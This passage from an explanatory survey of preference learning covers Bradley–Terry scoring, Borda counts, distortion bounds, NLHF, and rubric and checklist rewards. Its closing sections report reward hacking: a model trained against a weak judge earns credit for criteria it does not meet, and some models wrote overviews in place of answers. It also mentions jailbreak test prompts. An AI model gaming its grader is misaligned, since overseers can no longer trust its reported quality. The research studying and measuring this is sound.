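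| Pair | Choices | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60 to 40 | 0.4 |
| A against C | 60 to 40 | 0.4 |
| B against C | 88 to 12 | 2.0 |

A wins both of its comparisons, but the best-fitting scores are about 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C. B scores highest because it beats C by a very large margin, and A would have beaten C by as much if labellers had read more carefully.

Xing proved that the same choice frequencies are compatible with many combinations of value, attention and bias, so even unlimited data of this kind can't identify the right combination. Even when β is known, halving it roughly quadruples the minimum number of labels needed to tell which of two answers is better.

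Response times may contain some of the missing information. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. The response time carried 0.035 bits about how much closer it was. People averaged 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. Labelling platforms could also record response times, but these would probably be harder to interpret for medical answers, where a slow response may only mean that the text was long.

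### Choices that no scores can fit

Xing proved that scores can reproduce a set of choices exactly only if the log odds sum to zero around every loop of answers, such as from A to B to C and back to A. In the first table of choices, the sum is 1.10 + 1.10 − 2.20 = 0. In the example with hurried labellers, it is 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0, so no scores can reproduce those choices exactly, even though the majorities form a consistent ranking.

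Xing applied this idea to votes from Chatbot Arena. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. About 4.2% of the variation in the log odds was cyclic, meaning no set of scores could account for it. Chance produces some cyclic variation, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the best-fitting scores and found that the cyclic share averaged 2.5%. Only 0.8% of the simulations reached the observed share.

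That is good evidence against a single score per model, but the misfit is only 0.0034 bits per vote, and the evidence weakens when ties count as half a win for each side (p = 0.06). Inattention could be the cause, but pooling the votes of people who disagree can create cycles by itself. Averages over whole models are also weak evidence about the case that matters most for safety, which is a single answer with a well-hidden fault.

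Developers fit scores whether or not any scores can match people's choices exactly. Pukdee and colleagues showed that training then converges on the scores whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the real ones, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. In simulations where the formula held, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points as the data grew from 128 comparisons to 131,072. Where the formula didn't hold, the error fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 points, although the scores settled on the same values.

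The learned ranking can therefore depend on which pairs people saw. In the example with hurried labellers, tripling the number of comparisons between A and B would rank A first again, even if nobody changed their mind.

Coverage also matters on real data. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on general instructions from one of the four, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback got 82.2% right. The two trained on safety-related comparisons got 74.0% and 74.8%, even though they separated good and bad answers by nearly as wide a margin. Their training pairs gave less information about the differences that came up in the test. A choice counted as right if it agreed with another reward model, so the figures measure how well a preference carries over, not whether people hold it. A medical overseer whose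 labellers mostly compared answers for tone could expect a similar gap in emergencies.

### Ratings and graded choices

Letting labellers rate each answer separately would supply some of what comparisons lack, including a way to mark both answers as bad. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested whether ratings and comparisons at least agree on the winner. People rated answers from an early chatbot on a scale of 1 to 7, and separately compared pairs of the same answers, with "equal" as an option. The researchers then worked out which answer in each pair had the higher rating. Over 500 pairs, the two formats gave different verdicts 59.4% of the time. For the model GPT-3.5-Turbo, which did the same task on 42,000 pairs, the figure was 58%. (The paper's introduction has these two figures the wrong way round, so the human one sometimes appears as 58%.)

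The headline number overstates the conflict between formats because most of the disagreements involve ties. In about 45% of pairs, one format produced a winner and the other a tie. The formats named opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs, though that is about a third of the pairs in which both named one. People also disagree within a single format. Bansal and colleagues checked one labeller's comparisons against the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Ratings and comparisons agree about 63% of the time when scored the same way, so much of the inconsistency between formats could be ordinary disagreement between labellers.

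The feedback format affected the evaluation of finished systems. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the chosen answers with a reference model's, the comparison-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained one by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 points for the comparison-trained model and 5 for the rating-trained one. A developer who trains and tests with the same format may therefore overestimate a system's improvement.

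Wang and colleagues found much closer agreement between formats. Their labellers rated two answers for helpfulness, then chose between them on a six-step scale that ran from the first being much better to the second being much better, with no option for a tie. The difference in ratings correlated with the graded choice at 0.90. Some of this agreement must come from the procedure, since the same people gave both judgments in one sitting and the researchers averaged over several labellers. The comparisons still added detail, because labellers consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the cases where both had the same helpfulness rating.

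Wang and colleagues could compare the formats as training data because the questions and answers were identical. They measured how often each reward model picked the better answer on RewardBench, a test made up of answer pairs.

| Training data and method | Score |
|---|---|
| Choices, strength ignored | 91.5 |
| Choices, with stronger preferences counting more | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
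| Ratings first, then choices with strength | 93.7 |

A further adjustment to the combined model brought its score to 94.1. Wang and colleagues concluded that the format matters little as long as training uses everything the labellers recorded. But the differences are small, and a test made up of pairs can't measure whether a model rates both answers as unacceptable.

Developers have often discarded information about how strongly labellers prefer one answer to another. According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), labellers for Meta's Llama 3 marked four levels of preference, but the developers merged the top two and discarded all choices at the lower two. Liu and colleagues propose keeping every level by turning it into a probability. "Slightly better" might count as 0.75 and a tie as 0.5, and training then moves the predicted probability that people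 prefer that answer towards this number.

Letting labels express ties and degrees of preference improved accuracy in a test where a strong reward model generated the labels. A small Llama model trained on simple either/or choices judged 76.7% of unfamiliar pairs correctly. Accuracy rose to 80.2% when the labels allowed ties, and to 81.0% when they had five levels of preference. On familiar kinds of pairs, the gain was less than half a percentage point. The simulated labels were correct on average by construction, and human labellers may not use "slightly better" as consistently.

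To make grades more consistent, Liu and colleagues suggest telling labellers that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer this answer. This gives the grade an exact meaning, but it measures how many people would agree rather than how much is at stake. An overseer could truthfully give the same top grade to fixing a spelling mistake and to adding a missing heart attack warning, so for the fourth wish, a grade defined this way is no better than a plain choice.

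Going beyond choices and ratings has had mixed results. In their simulated control tasks, Metz and colleagues also averaged the reward models from all six kinds of feedback. The combination matched the best single kind on one running task, but on a walking task it did no better than the average of the six used separately. When they added errors to the feedback, ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy than descriptions. A reward model that closely tracked the true reward didn't reliably produce a better agent, so accuracy on tests like RewardBench may not predict how a trained chatbot behaves.

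### Are comparisons more reliable than ratings?

Koriyama and Liang repeat the common argument that comparisons are often easier to collect and more reliable than scores. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) gives the usual explanation, which is that comparisons don't need a shared scale. People need training to use a rating scale, and even then one person's 7 may be another's 5, and the same person may score the same thing differently on another day.

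Several studies have tested this by having people judge the same material in both formats. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 experts to rate and compare 150 Chinese paintings. *Leveraging Human Feedback to Scale Educational Datasets* (2023) had online workers either sort students' short answers into categories or compare them. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) had people rate and compare computer-generated gestures. The studies used different measures of agreement between judges, all of which equal 1 when agreement is perfect.

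| Study | Material | Ratings or categories | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Paintings | 0.697 | 0.795 |
| *Leveraging Human Feedback to Scale Educational Datasets* | Student answers | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| *To Rate or Not To Rate* | Gestures | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Comparisons were also about 6 seconds faster per page in the study of gestures. With student answers, using comparisons raised accuracy against the researchers' own marking from 73% to 86%. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) likewise found that comparing captions was faster and more consistent than rating them.

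A ranking built from comparisons usually uses more judgments than one built from ratings, which may explain its advantage. For each quality, each expert compared a painting with others about 24 times but rated it only once. Zhao and colleagues tested this explanation by giving both formats the same number of judgments, and comparisons kept their advantage. The evidence is fairly strong that people order things more consistently by comparing them than by rating them, at least for material they can take in quickly.

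This is less clear for long chatbot answers. Agreement on the graded choices in HelpSteer2-Preference was only 0.489 at first, and rose to 0.878 after the researchers removed outlying labels and dropped pairs without a clear winner. Labellers can also agree and still be wrong, for example if they all overlook the same wrong dose in an answer.

Pairwise comparison can make AI judges less reliable. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that putting two answers side by side magnifies unimportant differences in tone and style, and makes judges more likely to favour longer answers or answers in a particular position. The same judge can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

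Even in the study of paintings, comparisons couldn't replace ratings. The experts compared landscapes only with landscapes and figure paintings only with figure paintings, so their choices couldn't show whether the best landscape was better than the best figure painting. Zhao and colleagues ordered the paintings within each category by comparisons, then used paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on to place all the categories on one scale. The medical overseer would need something similar to judge whether a mediocre answer about chest pain is worse than a mediocre answer about hay fever.

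## Combining comparisons from many people and many questions

Comparisons are easy to combine because a program only has to count them. With more than two answers, the obvious method is to score each answer by the share of its comparisons that it wins. This is the *Borda count*, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it for elections in eighteenth-century France. In an election, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival the voter ranks lower.

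### Why RLHF reproduces the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that fitting one set of Bradley–Terry scores to everybody's choices ranks the answers by Borda count. The best-fitting scores are those at which a small change to any one score no longer raises the likelihood. For the Bradley–Terry formula, that happens when every answer satisfies

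sum of its predicted win rates against each rival = sum of its observed win rates against each rival

The right-hand side is the Borda count multiplied by the number of rivals. Suppose A won more often than B but A's score is no higher than B's. The formula would then predict no more wins for A than for B, which contradicts the equation. So the answer with more wins must have the higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data, that every pair is compared equally often, and that the reward model can give any answer any score.

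In the example of the hurried labellers, A beat both B and C by 60 to 40, and B beat C by 88 to 12. A therefore won 60% of its comparisons and B won 64%, so B got the highest score under this rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that the Borda count can fail to choose an option that beats every other head to head, as A did here. The outcome also depends on which other answers are in the data, since A would have won without C.

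### What the total leaves out

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a choice but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as who the labeller is. Ideally, the scores would rank answers by their average value across these contexts. In one of their examples, 60% of people value answer A at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value B at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values C at 2. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and B beats C by 90 to 10, so B again has the highest Borda count, even though its average value is less than half of A's. These choices are almost the same as those of the hurried labellers, although nobody in this example overlooked anything.

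Comparisons can't always show which option people value more on average, however they are counted. Suppose everyone values A at 0. In one population, half the people value B at 3 and half at −1, for an average of 1. In another, half value B at 1 and half at −3, for an average of −1. If people always choose the option they value more, both populations split 50–50 between A and B, so even unlimited data can't show whether B's average value is higher or lower than A's.

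The Borda count ranks answers by average value if people's opinions vary in the same way around every answer's average. It tends to fail when an answer matters a great deal to a few people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off and prefer answers that don't mention Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. RLHF trains the chatbot to leave the grants out. Most customers then have slightly less to read, but poorer students don't get information they need to afford college. They add that always following the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

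The experiment used a dataset from Anthropic in which labellers judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The test prompts were jailbreaks, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Reward model's training data | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Picked the more helpful answer to a harmless question |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness choices | 52.4% | 72.6% |
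| Harmlessness choices | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both together | 25.1% | 68.2% |

They then trained a reward model on both kinds of choice to predict a range of possible scores for each answer, and ranked answers by the bottom of the range. This penalises answers that look good by one criterion and bad by the other. The method ranked the harmful answer higher 13.4% of the time and was 66.2% accurate on helpfulness. The test covered only reward models, not chatbots trained with them, but it is fairly direct evidence that pooling two criteria in one score loses information.

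### One overseer, many questions

The same problem arises when a single overseer judges many questions. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) treats each question as a voter and each strategy the model could use as a candidate. In the paper's simplest example, the model can't tell three questions apart, so it has to use the same strategy for all of them.

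| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total value | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

For the medical assistant, the first two questions might be about ordinary heartburn and the third about a heart attack that feels like heartburn. Strategy A gives brief advice on antacids, B tells everyone to call an ambulance, and C says in one line when to call an ambulance, then gives the same advice as A.

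A comes first on two questions and last on the third, so it gets 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 points. C comes second every time and gets 3. RLHF therefore picks A, although C is worth 35% more. A majority vote would also pick A, because A beats each of the others on two questions. C loses to A by only 0.1 on two questions and beats it by 0.9 on the third, but the choices don't show these margins.

A less reliable labeller would give a better result if they made more mistakes when two answers were close in value, because their choices would then reflect the size of the differences. Suppose the labeller's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and an answer worth 1 beats an answer worth 0 in 99.3% of comparisons. A then beats C 62% of the time on each of the first two questions, but only 1% of the time on the third. Overall, C wins 58% of its comparisons with A and has the highest Borda count.

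### How much value can be lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) works out how far such mistakes can make up for the missing information when people disagree. In its model, each user gives every possible answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers by the Bradley–Terry formula, using those values. A number β sets how reliably users pick the answer they value more. The developer sees unlimited comparisons, but only one from each user.

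A method's distortion is the highest average value that any answer could give a population of users, divided by the average value of what the method produces, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 means that users always get the most value possible, and a distortion of 2 means that they may get only half of it.

Gölz and colleagues proved that when there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

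(β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

They also proved that RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this number if training can move the model any distance from where it started.

| β | How often users pick an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

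RLHF's exact distortion is unknown, but for large β it is at least about β, which is roughly twice the best possible distortion. The losses grow as people become more reliable, because reliable people make fewer of the mistakes that reveal how strong their preferences are.

The bound comes from the shape of the *sigmoid*, the S-shaped curve that turns a difference in value into a probability of choosing. If the curve were a straight line, an answer's average win rate would depend only on average values, and counting wins would find the best answer. But the curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. At β = 5, the probability rises at a rate of 1.25 per unit of value when the difference is very small, but by only 0.493 (from 50% to 99.3%) over the largest possible difference, which is one unit. The ratio of these rates is 2.53, so people with very weak preferences have about two and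 a half times as much influence on the count, per unit of value, as people with the strongest possible preferences.

The proof uses a population in which this imbalance makes the best answer impossible to identify from the comparisons. Suppose 1,000 people ask about heartburn, and only one of many possible answers, A, mentions heart attacks. For 92 of these people, A is worth 1 and every other answer is worth 0. For the other 908, A is worth 0 and every other answer is worth 0.04. A therefore has a total value of 92, against 36 for each of the others. When people compare A with any other answer, nearly all of the 92 and 45% of the 908 pick A, which adds up to 500 votes out of 1,000. The other answers also split 50–50 against each other. Since every pair is tied, a method can choose A only by luck.

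### Nash learning from human feedback

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (NLHF), Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) train a preference model that reads two answers together and predicts how often people would prefer one to the other, rather than scoring each answer separately. They then train the chatbot towards a mix of answers that no other mix would beat more than half the time. This mix is the equilibrium of a game in which two players each submit an answer and the one that people prefer wins. Voting theorists call this way of choosing a mix *maximal lotteries*.

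For Ada, Bo and Cy, whose preferences among short, medium and long answers form a cycle, NLHF would use each length a third of the time. Munos and colleagues analyse a similar cycle among three types of people. RLHF always gives one answer if one type is slightly rarer than the others, and always gives a different answer if that type is slightly more common. The NLHF mix hardly changes between the two cases.

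Gölz and colleagues proved that NLHF's distortion equals the lower bound, so no method can guarantee more from one comparison per user. No mix beats the NLHF mix, so it wins at least half of its comparisons with the most valuable mix. The two slopes of the sigmoid then limit how much less the NLHF mix can be worth, which at β = 5 is a factor of 2.53. RLHF has no such direct guarantee because it picks the answer with the best record against all the others. The proof for RLHF has to compare that answer with the most valuable one through the other answers, which applies the factor twice.

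There is less evidence about how NLHF performs in practice. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the mathematics, reports that one version beat an RLHF-trained model in 59.8% of comparisons between text summaries. An AI judge made those comparisons, and NLHF optimises for winning comparisons, so the figure is weak evidence of average value. According to the survey, NLHF is also harder to compute, because it has to find the best mix against the strongest opponent. Koriyama and Liang question whether preparing for the worst possible opponent is a sensible goal for a chatbot. NLHF also doesn't help with the three questions above if the labeller never makes a mistake, because it picks A, which beats both of the others.

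### Limits on drift from the base model

In practice, developers limit how far RLHF can move a model from where it started. They measure this distance by *KL divergence*, which reflects how much the model's probabilities of giving each answer have changed. Gölz and colleagues proved that NLHF's guarantee still holds under such a limit, when the comparison is with the best model the limit allows. But RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β.

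Their example has three possible answers, A, B and C. C is popular and appears in almost every comparison, perhaps because the developer collected the data from a stronger model. The model in training almost never writes C, and the limit on drift prevents it from learning to write it. It writes A and B about equally often, so training is in effect a choice between those two.

With β = 5, suppose 975 of 1,000 users value C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0, while the other 25 value B at 1 and the rest at 0. Against C, B would get 31 votes out of 1,000 and A would get 30, so B ends up with a higher score than A. Most people prefer A to B, but the scores barely reflect this because hardly anyone compared the two. RLHF therefore moves the model to B, which has an average value of 0.025, while A's average is 0.195, nearly eight times as high. At β = 10, the same construction can produce a ratio of more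 than 600.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 follow-up by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab, makes the exponential loss look much less alarming. It traces the loss to the mismatch between the answers that people compared and the answers that the model writes. For a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards, the distortion in a representative case is roughly β times B, where B is a limit on the logarithm of how much more common an answer is in the comparisons than in the model's output. If no answer is more than 1,000 times as common in the comparisons, B is about 7. With no mismatch, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion.

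The plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as moderate unless the mismatch is extreme, and presents this result as support for using RLHF. Because the loss depends on the mismatch, developers should be able to limit the loss by asking people to compare answers the model wrote before RLHF. A developer who reuses a public dataset of other models' answers can't assume that they closely match the model's own.

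The same mathematics applies to public leaderboards. Chatbot Arena ranks models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to votes from people with very different tasks. Gölz and colleagues point out that the top model could therefore be about β times less useful to the average visitor than a lower-ranked one. The Arena also shows new and highly ranked models more often, and for some ways of pairing models the possible gap has no limit. The paper describes what could happen but doesn't estimate the error in the actual rankings.

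### When the labeller never makes a mistake

Disagreement between users causes all of the losses in Gölz and colleagues' model, but Zhao and colleagues proved that large losses remain even with a single set of values, no errors and unlimited comparisons. They assume that a language model learns a fixed set of strategies from its initial training on text, and that later training changes only which strategy it uses for which question. Because the model can't distinguish every question from every other, later training has to sort the questions into groups and choose one strategy for each group.

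Their theorem shows that for every starting model and every training method that uses only comparisons, there is some set of values for which the trained model is worse than the best one available. The factor by which it is worse grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies, so going from 4 strategies to 100 would multiply the bound by five. Whitfill and Slocum proved only that ordinal choices can't always identify the best model, whereas this theorem shows that the resulting model can be many times worse than the best.

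Labelling errors help only if they follow the right formula. Zhao and colleagues considered a labeller who chooses each answer with a probability proportional to its value, so that an answer worth 0.9 beats one worth 0.3 three times out of four. This is also a Bradley–Terry model, but with values in place of exponentials. They showed that with such a labeller, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of strategies. Developers usually cannot check which formula labellers follow.

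Strategies like C in the table, which do well everywhere but rarely come first, are most at risk. Zhao and colleagues argue that careful reasoning is one of them. A model that *backtracks* stops partway through a solution to check or redo earlier steps. This rescues some answers but only lengthens most. Because the model can't predict which questions will need it, backtracking often is a sensible general policy. They examined the reasoning of DeepSeek R1, a model trained on problems with checkable answers, and found that the vast majority of its backtracking served no purpose. If backtracking rescues one answer in ten and slightly lengthens the other nine, it loses nine comparisons out of ten, however important the tenth question was.

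An experiment tested whether labellers would penalise backtracking. It used 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, each with two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro acted as the labeller and preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases, under both detailed and minimal instructions. This supports only part of the argument. Both answers were correct, so it was reasonable to prefer the shorter one. The experiment used no human labellers and didn't train a model on the choices. Labellers who saw only the final answers also couldn't have penalised backtracking, because they wouldn't have seen it.

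### How far the theorems apply

Distortion measures the worst case, and the proofs use populations constructed to make comparisons fail. Neither paper estimates how much value real chatbots lose. The theory also assumes that values are comparable between people, so a value of 1 counts the same for every user. It measures only the average, which can be high even if some users get nothing.

Each paper simplifies training differently. Gölz and colleagues analyse one prompt at a time and assume that the model can learn the best mix of answers for each prompt separately. This leaves out the trade-offs between questions that Zhao and colleagues study. Zhao and colleagues assume that later training only redirects abilities the model already has, which they acknowledge is actively debated. If training can also create new strategies, or teach a model to recognise when it needs each one, part of the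 loss could disappear.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) measured the loss using people's real ratings of four coffees. It simulated one comparison per person from those ratings, then used other ratings to measure how well each method served different groups. Under NLHF, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28, meaning that the best fixed mix for that group would have given it 28% more value. It is hard to know whether medical answers would give a higher figure, but the stakes there vary far more from person to person.

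### Ways to recover the lost information

Brodkey and colleagues' own remedy is to give different groups different answers. The developer specifies the groups in advance, and they may overlap. The method still needs only one comparison per user, and the amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of groups. Brodkey and colleagues proved that it achieves the best possible distortion bound in every group at once, and that a group's distortion approaches 1 if nearly all its members share a favourite. With the coffees, the worst group's distortion fell to 1.08. The method depends on having relevant information about each user. It would help the 92 people who need the heart attack warning only if that information, such as their age, distinguished them from the other 908.

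Several comparisons from the same person could also reveal the 92. If each of the 1,000 people compared A with two different rivals, and their choices were independent, about 275 would pick A both times, compared with 250 for any other answer. But standard methods ignore who made which choice. Gölz and colleagues showed that their lower bound still holds for any method, including RLHF and NLHF, that gives little weight to an answer that loses to every rival head to head. To do better, a method must sometimes choose an answer that most people reject in every comparison, which developers may find hard to defend.

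Zhao and colleagues suggest telling labellers to call a tie unless one answer is much better. In the three-question table, C would then tie with A on the first two questions and beat it on the third, so C would win. This suits tasks where answers either succeed or fail, but it discards the finer differences that comparisons are good at capturing. Developers could also tell labellers to reward backtracking, if they already know the model needs it.

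The most promising addition is probably a few cardinal judgments, such as flagging the worst answers or marking how large a difference is. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that, for n strategies, on the order of (log n)² numerical scores are enough to keep distortion below a constant that doesn't depend on n.

Whitfill and Slocum compared training on labellers' choices between answers with training on how much labellers would pay for the better answer. They used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could say which model they preferred overall. Training on choices favoured the preferred model 83% of the time, and training on amounts did so 90% of the time. In the 48 of 401 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on amounts favoured the preferred model 92% of the time and training on choices did so 33% of the time.

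The advantage was smaller in ordinary chatbot training. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, the win rate against GPT-4 rose from 3.8% to 5.9%. On held-out examples, the model trained on amounts did slightly better where the answers differed in substance (47.2% against 44.8%) and worse where they differed only in style (55.6% against 66.7%). Combining amounts from different people also requires a judgment about fairness. Whitfill and Slocum propose dividing each labeller's amounts by the spread of those amounts, so that people who offer larger sums don't dominate. But this also means that someone who cares more about every question counts no more than anyone else.

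## Rubrics and checklists

With a rubric, people can state the reasons for a preference and how much each one matters, which they can't do by choosing between two answers. A judge model usually checks which criteria an answer meets.

### From criteria to a reward

For the question about heartburn and pain down the left arm, the medical overseer might write the six criteria below. Answer A opens with a warning about a heart attack and advice to call an ambulance, then recommends an antacid in one sentence. Answer B is long. It recommends an antacid, gives a dose without a source, lists foods that cause heartburn, and ends with the same warning and advice.

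| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a possible heart attack in the first sentence | 10 | Met | Not met |
| Tells the person to call an ambulance | 6 | Met | Met |
| Recommends a type of antacid | 4 | Met | Met |
| Lists foods that can cause heartburn | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Has no more than 60 words | 2 | Met | Not met |
| Gives a dose without a source | −5 | Not met | Met |

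The reward is usually a normalised sum:

reward = points for all the criteria met / total of the positive points

The positive points add up to 25. Answer A gets 10 + 6 + 4 + 2 = 22 points, which is a reward of 0.88. Answer B gets 6 + 4 + 3 − 5 = 8 points, or 0.32.

HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, uses this formula. Researchers mostly use HealthBench to test models, though some also train on it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that gives points for avoiding a fault instead of subtracting points for committing it. Under this variant, A gets 27 out of 30 and B gets 13.

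The rubric conveys some things that comparisons left out. The first criterion makes explicit that order matters, and a low total shows that an answer is bad even if every alternative is worse. The wish about doses is still not a flat prohibition, because B more than makes up for the 5 points it loses by recommending an antacid and listing foods. The overseer also has to replace "far worse" with a number. In this rubric, an answer loses five times as many points for failing to open with the warning as for being too long.

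That ratio holds only within one question. Suppose the rubric for a question about hay fever gives 4 points for naming a suitable medicine and 2 for brevity. A long answer then loses 2/6 of the reward, or 0.33. This is almost as much as an answer about chest pain loses for a late warning, which is 10/25, or 0.40.

The usual training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), removes even this difference. It samples several answers to the same question, often 16, then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's spread. Suppose half the answers about hay fever are too long, half the answers about chest pain give the warning late, and the answers to each question are otherwise equally good. Training then pushes as hard for brevity in the first case as for early warnings in the second. The overseer's fourth wish is lost between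 questions, much as it was with comparisons.

### What training on rubrics gains

Developers could already train models on questions with one checkable answer, such as a mathematics problem or a program that has to pass tests. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that this is the same as using a rubric with one criterion. If the criterion is "matches the known answer" and is worth one point, the formula gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Adding criteria extends the method to questions that have no single correct answer.

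Gunjal and colleagues had language models use reference answers to write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical questions and 20,000 science questions. They then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o-mini judging its answers against the rubrics. For comparison, they trained another copy on ratings from 1 to 10 that GPT-4o-mini gave without a rubric. The best rubric-trained model scored up to 31% higher than this copy on HealthBench and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

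The smaller gain, on multiple-choice questions, is more trustworthy because those questions give a model much less opportunity to exploit a grader's mistakes. GPT-4o-mini graded answers both in training and on HealthBench, so a model that had learned to exploit its mistakes in training would also have done well on HealthBench.

The best model's reward came from a judge that read the whole rubric and gave each answer one overall rating. This worked better than a weighted sum of separate verdicts. Rubrics written for each question also worked better than a fixed list of general criteria.

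Gunjal and colleagues also compared sources of rubrics by training on 3,500 HealthBench questions and testing on 1,000 others.

| What the judge had when it rated answers in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that doctors wrote | 34.8% |
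| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone accounts for nearly two thirds of the improvement over plain ratings. A model given a good answer also wrote rubrics about as useful as the doctors'. But Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) found in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* that, with everyday and scientific questions, human-written rubrics beat model-written ones on seven of nine measures.

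Checklists can also be derived from what a user asks for. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, did this for 130,000 instructions that people had given to chatbots. For each instruction, small models wrote answers of varying quality, and a larger model turned the ways those answers could fail into weighted yes-or-no questions. A judge model scored each answer on each question from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 such scores to reduce noise. Where a short program could check a question exactly, they averaged its result with the judge's score.

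They used the totals only to decide which of two answers was better. They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on those pairs with direct preference optimisation. The other models in the table had the same kind of training but a different way of choosing the better answer.

| How the better answer was chosen | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
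|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork, a leading reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| The same judge without a checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

InFoBench and FollowBench test whether a model follows detailed instructions, and the other two test general conversation. Checklists were the only method that improved scores on every benchmark in the study, and the comparison with the same judge shows that the gain came from the checklist itself. The title overstates the result, though, because the reward model did better on general conversation, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. Checklist scores were also worse than reward models at identifying the safer of two answers (71.4% against 93.0% for Skywork).

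In early runs, some models learned to write an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. In response, Viswanathan and colleagues added a maximum-weight item to every checklist for addressing the request directly and leaving out irrelevant material.

### When the judge is wrong

A model trained on a rubric can gain reward without improving if the judge credits criteria that the answer doesn't meet, or if the answer meets the criteria but gets worse in some way they don't cover. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for judge errors by keeping the rubric and changing the judge. They looked for gaps in the rubric by using the same strong judges with and without it.

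They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions, using rubrics from a public collection called RubricHub. For each subject, they trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the results but was not used in training. On answers generated before training, the weak judge matched the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while the stronger judge matched it on 92% of both.

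Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training judge now credited but hadn't credited at the previous check. Their main measure, the *exploitation rate*, is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

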